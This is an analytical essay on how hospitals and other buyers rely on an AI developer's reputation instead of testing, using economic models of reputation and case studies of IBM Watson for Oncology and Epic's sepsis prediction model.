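# Developer reputation as a substitute for evidence in the adoption of AI systems

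## Why buyers rely on a developer's reputation

Hospitals, government departments and companies buy many of their AI systems from outside developers. Before buying a system, they can test it on their own data, ask for test results from elsewhere, or go by the developer's reputation. Reputation substitutes for evidence when they rely on it alone. Economists have studied the same habit in other markets since the 1970s, and their work explains why it is often sensible and when it is not.

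Suppose a hospital wants software to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse, and two suppliers bid. One is a well-known company whose earlier products run in hospitals across the country, but nobody has tried its new model on this hospital's patients. The other is a small company unknown to the purchasing committee, but its model did well in a trial on the hospital's own past records. The committee has to decide how much weight to give the first company's reputation against the second company's one good result.

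### Reputation and the things near it

Reputation is what buyers believe about a developer from its past products, size and standing. Validation is testing whether a system does what it is meant to do, on data that its makers did not use to build it. In external validation, people other than the developer do the testing, on data from a place the developer did not use. In local evaluation, the adopting institution tests the system on its own data and in its own work. A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital's patients, equipment and record-keeping, and those patterns may not hold at the next hospital, so good results from the developer's own site do not guarantee that it will work well elsewhere. In the example, only the small company has a local result.

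Buyers accept several other substitutes for evidence, which people often confuse with reputation. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement, without the supporting evidence, and even a start-up with no reputation can sign one. An installed base is the set of institutions that already use a product, and a famous company's new product may not have one yet. Buyers may also rely on a regulator's approval of an earlier product or an earlier use, on a low price, or on the system coming free with something they already have.

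Purchasing forms tend to score a developer's reputation together with its customer base and longevity. HFMA's *AI Vendor Evaluation Form*, a scoring sheet from a US association for healthcare finance staff, combines all three in a single "Market Presence" mark. It gives that mark medium weight and, rightly, gives high weight to model performance and clinical validation evidence. But in the sheet's sample comparison, Vendor B gets the top marks for market presence and model performance and the lowest for clinical validation evidence, and HFMA still describes it as "a strong candidate for clinical applications". The sample doesn't show what the high performance mark is based on, given that the validation evidence is the weakest of the three.

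### What a seller loses by cheating

The economic argument for relying on a seller's reputation starts with goods whose quality buyers can judge only after purchase. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps their sellers honest when no court will enforce the promise. In their model, every firm can make either a good version of a product or a cheaper version of minimum quality, buyers cannot tell the two apart before buying, and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Buyers talk to one another freely, so a firm can pass off the cheaper version as the good one only once. By the next period, all buyers know what it did and no longer trust it with such a purchase.

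That threat works only if the price is above cost. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good version, a firm earns nothing extra by staying honest, so it will cheat, and buyers who foresee this will pay only for the minimum quality. When the price is above cost, an honest firm earns a premium on every future sale, and it keeps its word as long as the present value of those premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler interpret brand advertising in the same way, as an investment in its name that a firm loses if it cheats.

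How large must the premium be? Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived a schedule of prices for each level of quality. Write c(q) for the cost of making quality q, c(q₀) for the cost of the minimum quality, and r for the interest rate per period. A firm that keeps quality up earns p(q) − c(q) now and in every later period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times that sum today. A firm that cuts to the minimum earns p(q) − c(q₀) once and leaves the market. Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, and the threat of new entrants keeps the price from rising any further, so that

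p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

Suppose the good version costs $100 to make, the minimum version costs $60, and the interest rate is 5% per period. If buyers learn the true quality after one period, the premium is $2. The earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, also covers buyers who are slower to find out. If quality takes five periods to show, the premium rises to about $11. If buyers detect the true quality only one time in ten, it rises to $20. Infrequent purchases also raise it. Where the actual premium is below these amounts, reputation no longer deters the seller from cutting quality.

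The argument therefore holds only if buyers notice failures, trace them to the seller and then take their business elsewhere. All three conditions are hard to meet with AI systems in large institutions. When a warning model fails to flag a patient who is getting worse, staff see nothing unusual, so they learn about its false alarms long before they learn about its misses. Hospitals that used the sepsis model from the records company Epic had this problem. When harm is discovered, the model is only one possible cause, alongside the clinician's actions and the way the hospital set the model up. And a hospital that buys its electronic health record (EHR), the software in which it keeps patient records, from the same company as its AI models cannot easily switch to another seller.

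Rasmusen (2016) divides theories of reputation into those in which a good firm needs to make its quality known and those in which any firm might cheat and needs a reason not to. The premium belongs to the second kind, since it gives a seller a reason to deliver what it knows how to deliver. But a developer that has never seen a hospital's data may not know whether its model works there. Concern for its reputation might lead it to find out, but that concern is not evidence that the model works.

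### One name on several products

Buyers are often considering a supplier's newest product, while the supplier's reputation comes from its older ones. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, argued that the shared name works like a bond, a sum that the firm forfeits if it misleads. If the new product turns out badly, buyers may conclude that the old one is bad too, and the firm loses sales of both. A firm that doubts its new product therefore has reason not to use the name, so buyers can treat the name as some evidence of quality, provided the firm has enough to lose. Rasmusen cites research on one such case, in which a new product sold under an established name failed and existing customers then bought less of the original.

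Later work narrowed the claim. The 1988 model assumed that launching a product under an existing name costs more than launching it under a new one. Sridhar Moorthy, a marketing scholar, assumed in 2012 that it costs less, as practitioners commonly say, and found that the name can then signal quality only under very restricted conditions. Wernerfelt (2012), in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality*, admitted never having liked the original assumption, but replied that a shared name has hidden costs for the older product and that these could restore the signal. More important for AI buyers, Miklós-Thal (2012) found in *Linking reputations through umbrella branding* that buyers can infer from a shared name that the qualities of two products are correlated, but not that either is high.

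Whether buyers can rely on a supplier's reputation when judging a new product depends on how similar it is to the supplier's earlier ones. Kevin Lane Keller reported that brand extensions succeed when buyers see a close fit between the old product and the new. In *A Model of Brand Architecture Choice*, buyers pool a firm's record across markets more when the markets are more closely related, though when they are very closely related, the firm is also tempted to coast on the shared name. An EHR and a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate may come from the same supplier and appear on the same screen, but keeping a database running takes different skills from making correct predictions for a given set of patients. A buyer who trusts the model because the EHR works well is assuming a fit that nobody has shown. Even a single product may change over time, since a supplier can replace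 the model and keep the name.

### Copying earlier buyers, and avoiding blame

The famous supplier in the example also has customers all over the country. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that such a customer list can be weak evidence. In a hospital version of their model, a product is equally likely to be worth adopting or not, and hospitals decide one after another. Each forms a private impression that is right 75% of the time, and each sees what the earlier hospitals chose but not why. The first follows its impression. The second does the same if its impression agrees with the first hospital's choice; if not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third adopts even if its own impression is bad, because two adoptions outweigh one contrary impression. The fourth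 learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted anyway, so it also adopts whatever its own impression, and every later hospital does the same for the same reason.

In this setting, the hospitals settle on the correct choice with probability 0.81, which is barely better than one hospital judging alone. Another thousand adopters would not improve it, because hospitals that copy others do not reveal their own impressions. If the hospitals pooled their impressions instead, a majority among just 25 of them would be right more than 99% of the time.

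Copying also stops easily when new information becomes public. Bikhchandani and colleagues added occasional public releases of information to their model, each no more reliable than one buyer's impression. With an average of one release per 1,000 adopters, the probability that buyers end up making the right choice rises from 0.81 to 0.86, and with ten it rises to 0.98. So a single published external validation can carry more information than a long list of customers who copied one another. In the same model, if the best-informed buyer decides first, everyone else copies that decision. A prestigious teaching hospital that adopts early may therefore be the only institution on a customer list that formed its own judgment.

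One of their examples comes from medicine. Surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils for decades without support from controlled studies. In England in 1938, the rate in some regions was half the national average and in others three times as high, and the only explanation anyone could find was variation in medical opinion. They also acknowledge that their model assumes a product is worth the same to everybody, a limit that matters for AI. When a product's value differs from one buyer to the next and buyers cannot see the differences, some will copy others and choose a product that does not suit them.

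Strictly speaking, a buyer who copies other buyers is relying on the supplier's installed base, not its reputation. But a long customer list helps give a supplier a good reputation, which in turn attracts more customers.

The person who signs the contract may want to avoid blame as well as get a system that works. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which a manager imitates an earlier manager in order to look capable. The same logic applies to purchasing. If an unknown company's product fails, the choice looks like one person's poor judgment, whereas a manager whose famous product fails at many hospitals at once made the same mistake as everyone else. A manager may still choose the famous product for this reason while privately doubting it. The wish to avoid blame can also discourage testing, since a poor result on file would remove the excuse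 that everyone made the same mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose nine of the famous supplier's ten earlier products worked. If the hospital's committee treated every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before seeing that record (a uniform prior), it should now put the chance that the supplier's next product of the same kind works at (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83.

That figure assumes that the new product is of the same kind. Suppose there is only an even chance that the new use resembles the old ones, and that if it doesn't, products like this succeed 40% of the time. The estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.62. A record of 99 successes in 100 would raise it only to 0.69, and even a perfect record could not raise it above 0.70 while the doubt about resemblance remains.

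Suppose the hospital also runs a local test that 90% of working systems pass, as do 20% of failing ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the estimated probability that the system works from 0.62 to 0.88, and a fail lowers it to 0.17. In a hundred such purchases, about 38 systems would not work. The test would catch 31 of them but would also reject six working systems.

The small company has no record, so its product starts at the same 40% probability. Passing the local test raises that to 75%, which makes it a better choice than the untested famous product at 62%. If the committee had ignored the question of resemblance and left the famous supplier at 83%, it would have chosen the famous supplier, so the decision depends on the assumption about resemblance. All the inputs here are invented, and a real committee would have trouble agreeing on them, but it makes some assumption of this kind whenever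 it buys based on a supplier's name.

### Experiments on the supplier's name

Showing buyers the same AI system under different developers' names would directly measure how much reputation influences them, but almost no studies have done this with people who buy for institutions.

Consumer surveys show that people can trust an AI platform without having used it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among their three most trusted AI platforms. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 60%. Individuals choosing a chat assistant have far less at stake than a hospital choosing an AI system.

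The closest experiment with professionals is *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022). In it, 114 German radiologists each made ten choices between two hypothetical AI tools, with the option of taking neither. The tools varied in application, quality, time saved, price and type of supplier. The supplier was a maker of scanning equipment, an established radiology software company or an AI start-up. The radiologists slightly favoured the start-up, but supplier type had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.14). It accounted for about 8% of the relative importance of the non-price features, against 38% for time saved and 22% for quality.

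This result suggests that clinicians who have performance information and believe it care little about what sort of company sells the product. The design cannot show that reputation does not matter, because the radiologists chose among types of supplier, not named companies. More importantly, each description stated how good the tool was. A respondent who already knows that a tool detects anomalies a radiologist would miss has no need to guess its quality from the maker's identity, as buyers do when they lack that information.

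Other studies do not test the supplier's reputation. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Curiello, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes a choice experiment with staff who advise on AI purchases in Britain's National Health Service. Its literature review lists vendor reputation as a factor in procurement, but the experiment tested only usability, fairness, accuracy, explainability and adaptability to standards. In an interim analysis of 33 people, no feature reached statistical significance. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments on medical AI, which covered 163 features in total. Its classification of those features includes privacy, cost, response time and presentation format, but not the developer's name or reputation. Every choice in those experiments was hypothetical. A better test would describe the same system under two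 real company names and withhold the performance results from half of the respondents.

For now, evidence on how institutions use reputation has to come from records of actual purchases. Buyers in these records usually relied on several substitutes for evidence at once, and four questions help to separate them. First, what did the buyer know about the system when it decided? Second, what stood in for the missing evidence, such as the developer's name, an attestation, use by other customers, an earlier approval, a low price or political standing? A hospital that took a model because it came free with its EHR was relying on price rather than reputation, even if the supplier was famous. Third, what did later testing show, and who did it? Fourth, how much money, staff time and delay would testing beforehand have involved, compared with what the buyer stood to lose if the system did not work?

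## IBM Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat the two highest-rated players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in an exhibition match. Later that year IBM began working with the health insurer WellPoint on a Watson system to help doctors diagnose and treat cancer. It then developed separate tools with two famous cancer hospitals. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston paid for the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never went into clinical use. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in several countries. The tools are easy to confuse, but the failure of the Oncology Expert Advisor is not evidence about Watson for Oncology.

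Watson's quiz win was little evidence that it could interpret patient records or choose cancer treatments. A quiz clue is a clean sentence with one correct answer, which the host can confirm within seconds. In oncology, the system has to work out the patient's condition from records full of abbreviations and errors, and there is often no single correct treatment. Good doctors disagree about the same patient, especially after a first treatment has failed, and it may take years to learn whether a choice helped. Watson had shown that it could find facts in a large body of text, which might help a doctor look up a trial but is much easier than choosing a treatment. A shared brand is evidence of a new product's quality only to the extent that the new product resembles the old one.

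### The MD Anderson project

The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* quotes the University of Texas System's auditors on how the project began. Lynda Chin, a senior researcher at MD Anderson, approached IBM with the idea of using Watson to improve cancer treatment. The hospital signed its first contract in June 2012, for a pilot on one group of leukaemia patients, and made an initial payment of $2.4 million. When the partners announced the work in October 2013, The Texas Tribune (2013) introduced Watson as the supercomputer best known for its winning streak on *Jeopardy!*

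According to CIO, the project expanded to five more types of leukaemia after eight months and to lung cancer two years later, and the partners extended the IBM contract 12 times. In 2015, a leukaemia specialist called Watson's ability to summarise a patient's history "amazing", according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. In 2016, MD Anderson replaced its medical records software, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to the new system. IBM stopped supporting the Advisor that September.

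The auditors published their review on January 31, 2017. They put the total cost at $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). About $39 million went to IBM. Press accounts of the audit give figures of $21 million to $23 million for the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan.

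Only one of the seven service agreements went through competitive bidding. The auditors examined six purchases made without competition, worth a total of $51.4 million, and found that two lacked the required formal justification and approval. Ars Technica reported that some fees were just below the amount that required approval from the university's governing board. Chin also kept the project out of the IT department's approval process, on the grounds that it was research. When the auditors checked ten invoices, they found evidence of proper review and approval for two. The hospital had also spent donations it had not yet received, which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

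Chin disputed much of this in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said that IT leaders had attended the weekly meetings and that the contractors had delivered what they owed, though not exactly as the contracts had described it 18 months earlier. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that goals shift in research but said the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised ones.

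The auditors wrote that their report was not an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. IBM made the same point in its reply, which Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) printed in full. Yet IBM also said that Watson had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer, "as reported in the state's finding". The audit reported only that oncology staff said their own internal pilot had reached nearly 90%, and that the system needed significant updating before anyone could test it further. The auditors also recorded that IBM's agreement with the hospital at the time described the system as not ready for clinical use and prohibited using it to treat patients.

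### How Watson for Oncology ranked treatments

The Sloan Kettering product reached the market while MD Anderson was still paying for its own. The fullest account of the product is a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American also published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A staff member entered the patient's details, or the software extracted them from the medical record for a clinician to check. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red), and attached supporting journal articles.

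A couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors had decided which facts about a patient Watson needed and which treatment it should then rank highest. The supporting articles came from a separate search and did not determine the ranking. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, described one result. For some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that Kang normally used only when it had spread there. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread, and Watson could not explain the choice.

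STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the system for bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a colour for each treatment option in patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, although there was little evidence for any of the options. The team would add real cases from the hospital in later sessions, but these would train Watson on which treatments the doctors preferred, not on which patients lived longer. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this as "a very unapologetic bias", arguing that long experience is the next best thing where no trial exists. That is a reasonable argument for asking a Sloan Kettering doctor's opinion, but it doesn't establish that software can reproduce the opinion correctly for a patient in Seoul or Bangkok.

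By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the product, at $200 to $1,000 per patient depending on how many Watson products they bought. Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of only two American buyers, announced its purchase in February 2017, within weeks of the MD Anderson audit. IBM said that Sloan Kettering's specialists had validated the system before hospitals began using it, but this was not external validation because Sloan Kettering had also supplied the system's answers. STAT found no independent study of whether the product worked, and IBM had run no clinical trials of it. Andrew Norden, a deputy health chief at IBM until August 2017, thought a trial was unnecessary and compared the product to parachutes, which nobody tests in randomised trials. Unlike the benefit of a parachute, however, the benefit of one cancer treatment over another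 is usually not obvious without a trial.

### What the agreement studies measured

Buyers could instead read concordance studies, in which researchers entered a hospital's cases into Watson and counted how often its advice matched the choice of the tumour board, the group of specialists who decide on treatment. All but one of the studies available in 2017 came from paying customers, had IBM staff as co-authors, or both.

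The best-known study of Watson's agreement with doctors comes from Manipal Hospitals in India. Its cancer chief told The ASCO Post that the hospital adopted Watson first and then set out to compare its advice with that of the hospital's own experts. Fierce Biotech's *IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options* gives the results for 638 breast cancer patients. Agreement was 90% overall, but 80% where the cancer had not spread to other parts of the body and 45% where it had. Since 80% and 45% cannot average to 90%, the overall figure must rest on a looser definition of agreement, which probably included treatments that Watson had listed only "for consideration", as later studies often did.

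Agreement rates in other countries varied by cancer and location. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports lung cancer rates of 96.4% in India, 96.9% in China and 93% among past cases at a hospital in Thailand. For breast cancer, the rates were 93%, 79% and 70%, respectively. The main reason for disagreement in China was what patients could afford, while in Thailand it was often regional guidelines. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. An unpublished Danish study found agreement of about 33%. A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 studies of the product, with rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. Much of this variation reflects how closely local practice resembled New York's.

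Even a high rate of agreement is not evidence that patients benefit. When Watson agrees with a hospital's tumour board, the patient gets the treatment the board would have chosen anyway, so Watson's advice can improve treatment there only when the two disagree. At Manipal they disagreed on about 64 of the 638 patients, and the agreement rate would have been 90% whether Watson's choice was better for all 64 or dangerous for all 64. Norden conceded that the study was not designed to show who was right, but still said that the 90% figure validated the system as useful. He also co-wrote the published paper, Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues (2018), *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*.

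A better argument for the product concerns patients who have no tumour board. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal said that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. If the alternative is a generalist with little cancer training, software that usually matches a good tumour board could help patients a lot. But generalists are the doctors least able to notice a bad recommendation, and at Manipal, Watson's recommendations matched the board's much less often for patients whose cancer had spread. Researchers would have to compare outcomes for patients treated with and without the system to find out whether such hospitals benefit.

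Looking back at patients' outcomes is a poor way to tell whether Watson's advice helped them. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined prognosis as well as agreement in gastric cancer patients in China. The 2026 review found that agreement tends to be lower for older patients and those with advanced disease. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice might therefore live longer simply because they were younger or less ill.

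### Training on invented cases

In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM slides that Norden had presented in June and July 2017. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which company specialists and customers had found while IBM was promoting the product around the world. The slides attributed these errors largely to the training, for which IBM's engineers and the Sloan Kettering doctors had used a small number of "synthetic" cases, or invented patients, and had relied on the views of a few specialists. But IBM had said that the recommendations drew on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

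Invented cases let doctors cover rare combinations of symptoms in training, but an invented patient has no outcome, so the case records only what the doctor who wrote it would have done. The slides are credible evidence that errors occurred because IBM's own medical staff wrote them for management. However, they list examples without giving an error rate, and Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. IBM told Fortune that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" of the product, which by then covered 13 cancers. It also said that 230 hospitals used its "oncology and genomics offerings". That figure includes customers of more than one product, and even an exact count would not have addressed the complaint about unsafe advice.

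The product's history at IBM ended in 2022, when the company sold its Watson Health business to a private equity firm.

### What the buyers relied on

MD Anderson provides the clearest evidence of reliance on IBM's name. In 2012 there was no finished cancer product to test, and the auditors' account of the project's origins moves directly from Watson's quiz win to Chin's approach to IBM. Other factors also mattered. Staff recalled an understanding that IBM would get the work because Watson was proprietary and MD Anderson would have exclusive use of it, which concerns the technology more than IBM's record. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* suggests that a donor's $50 million pledge may have persuaded the team that it did not need to worry about budget approvals.

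The partner hospital's reputation probably mattered at least as much as IBM's in the adoption of Watson for Oncology. IBM promoted Sloan Kettering in press releases as the system's only trainer, and the hospital's reputation was more relevant than IBM's because its doctors treat cancer and had supplied the answers. Sloan Kettering's role also put some buyers off. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands said that hospitals there had not signed up because the system relied too heavily on the preferences of a few American doctors.

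Marketing seems to have shaped what some American buyers thought they were getting. A medical director at Jupiter called the system "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey group that used a version of it, believed that its database showed which treatments had worked best around the world. Neither description was correct, but both resemble IBM's own claims. The head of Watson Health had told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias, a remark that IBM later said referred to Watson in general. In South Korea, the head of Gachon University Gil Medical Center's Watson programme said that AI was coming to all of medicine, so the hospital might as well start early, a reason unrelated to reputation. Only a few people made these remarks to reporters, most of them after buying the product, so the remarks cannot show how much each influence mattered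 in other purchases.

Testing first would have cost much less. At $200 to $1,000 per patient, running 100 past cases through Watson would have cost $20,000 to $100,000 at full price, plus the time to enter them. The tumour board's decisions would already have been on file for comparison. Such a test could have revealed a poor fit, though it could not have shown that patients benefit. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen compared Watson's advice with its own doctors' choices, found that they agreed in about a third of cases, and decided not to buy. MD Anderson could not test a product that did not yet exist, but it could have made each new contract depend on results from the first $2.4 million pilot. Engadget noted that MD Anderson's payments did not depend on meeting tangible goals.

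## The Epic sepsis model in US hospitals

Epic's sepsis model came with software that hospitals already ran, whereas Watson for Oncology required a contract for a new product. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, supplies the electronic health record software in about half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Doctors often cannot be sure that a patient has sepsis until late, and delay makes death more likely, so a few hours' warning could be valuable.

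The first version was a logistic regression. It calculated a weighted sum of a fixed set of facts about the patient, including whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, using fixed weights, and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert to staff. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

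### How the model reached hospitals

By mid-2021, 170 Epic customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, Epic told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Epic did not charge for it, and some customers earned money by adopting Epic's models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a July 2021 STAT investigation, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and required members to use some sepsis model, not necessarily Epic's. That is a fair correction, but for most members the cheapest way to meet the requirement would have been the free model already in their software.

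Before the model's release, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not reviewed it and no third party had tested it, according to STAT's *Epic’s AI shows need for stronger oversight* (2022). No one had run a randomised trial to see whether patients did better with it.

Epic said that administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read accuracy figures on its UserWeb site. Epic's document gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Only people with a customer login could read the document. In ContagionLive's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary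 tools*, Singh, a Michigan researcher who later tested the model, said that without independent evaluation it is "hard to know how much to trust a model's confidential information sheet".

A hospital in 2019 therefore knew what Epic had measured at other hospitals but not how the model would perform on its own patients. The record shows fairly directly that hospitals instead based their decisions on Epic's own figures, a price of zero or less, and the convenience of a model that already ran inside the EHR. Epic's reputation probably helped, since a hospital that trusts a company with all its patient records has little reason to doubt the company's accuracy figures. But no hospital seems to have said publicly that it adopted the model because of Epic's name, so the evidence that reputation mattered is weaker here than at MD Anderson.

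### The Michigan test

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had a licence for the model. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee there that oversaw machine learning, became curious about suppliers that disclosed little about their tools' performance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Singh's team then carried out the first independent test, published as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The team compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

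The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold that Michigan Medicine had chosen, a score of 6, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts were somewhat informative, since only 5% of the patients without one had sepsis. Over the 319 days of the study, the model flagged about 22 patients a day, of whom about 19 did not have sepsis.

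Many of the correct alerts would not have helped either, because doctors were already treating the patient. The Michigan team found that the model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 alerts.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. It also said that they had used a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that a higher one would give bedside doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

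However, the threshold was within the range that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alarms, but it could not have found any more of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably have missed others. In response to a later study, Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review that a threshold several points above what most customers used would make alerts less timely (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*). The AUC takes in every possible threshold, so Michigan's choice cannot explain why the AUC was 0.63 instead of 0.76 or more.

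The point about tuning is stronger. Some hospitals told STAT that patients had benefited after staff refined the model, though this took at least a year. Epic also cited Prisma Health, where deaths from sepsis fell by 22% after the model was introduced, and Yale, where they fell by 7%. The Michigan test did not measure these outcomes, which matter most to patients. But Epic gave these figures without a comparison group, and hospitals that install a sepsis model usually pay more attention to sepsis in other ways at the same time.

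Most of the gap between the two sets of figures probably came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and Singh pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The researchers used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

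The model's test results can depend heavily on the cutoff time for counting scores. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the order makes the score jump at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at three o'clock. If the testers count every score before three o'clock, they credit the model with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how a second Michigan team found signs of this in the records of 77,000 adults. Some of the information behind the scores became available only after clinicians suspected sepsis.

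Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis. The figures of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's document may therefore have been accurate. They measured how well the model predicted cases that doctors would recognise and hospitals would bill for, but a hospital that wants an early warning needs to know how well the model finds patients whom doctors have not yet noticed. Customers could learn the difference only by reading the document closely or testing the model themselves.

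### Different results at different hospitals

Researchers later tested the first version on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network, from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

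*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, lists the results for each hospital. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. Sepsis was involved in 12% of encounters at the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs and 4% to 5% at the two with the highest.

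Copying other buyers is risky when a product's value varies this much between hospitals. A hospital where the model had an AUC of 0.72 could have recommended it in good faith to another in the same network where it performed little better than chance. The second hospital would probably have had sicker patients, who most needed good warnings.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in 2022. Company documents showed three main changes, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model depend less on antibiotic orders. These changes address the main criticisms of the first version. The new model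 also combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights.

Independent tests show that the new version improves on the old. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. Its first author also led the 2021 Michigan study. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran unseen on the same patients, so the two could be compared directly. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, depending on the site, and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. With thresholds set to find 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old.

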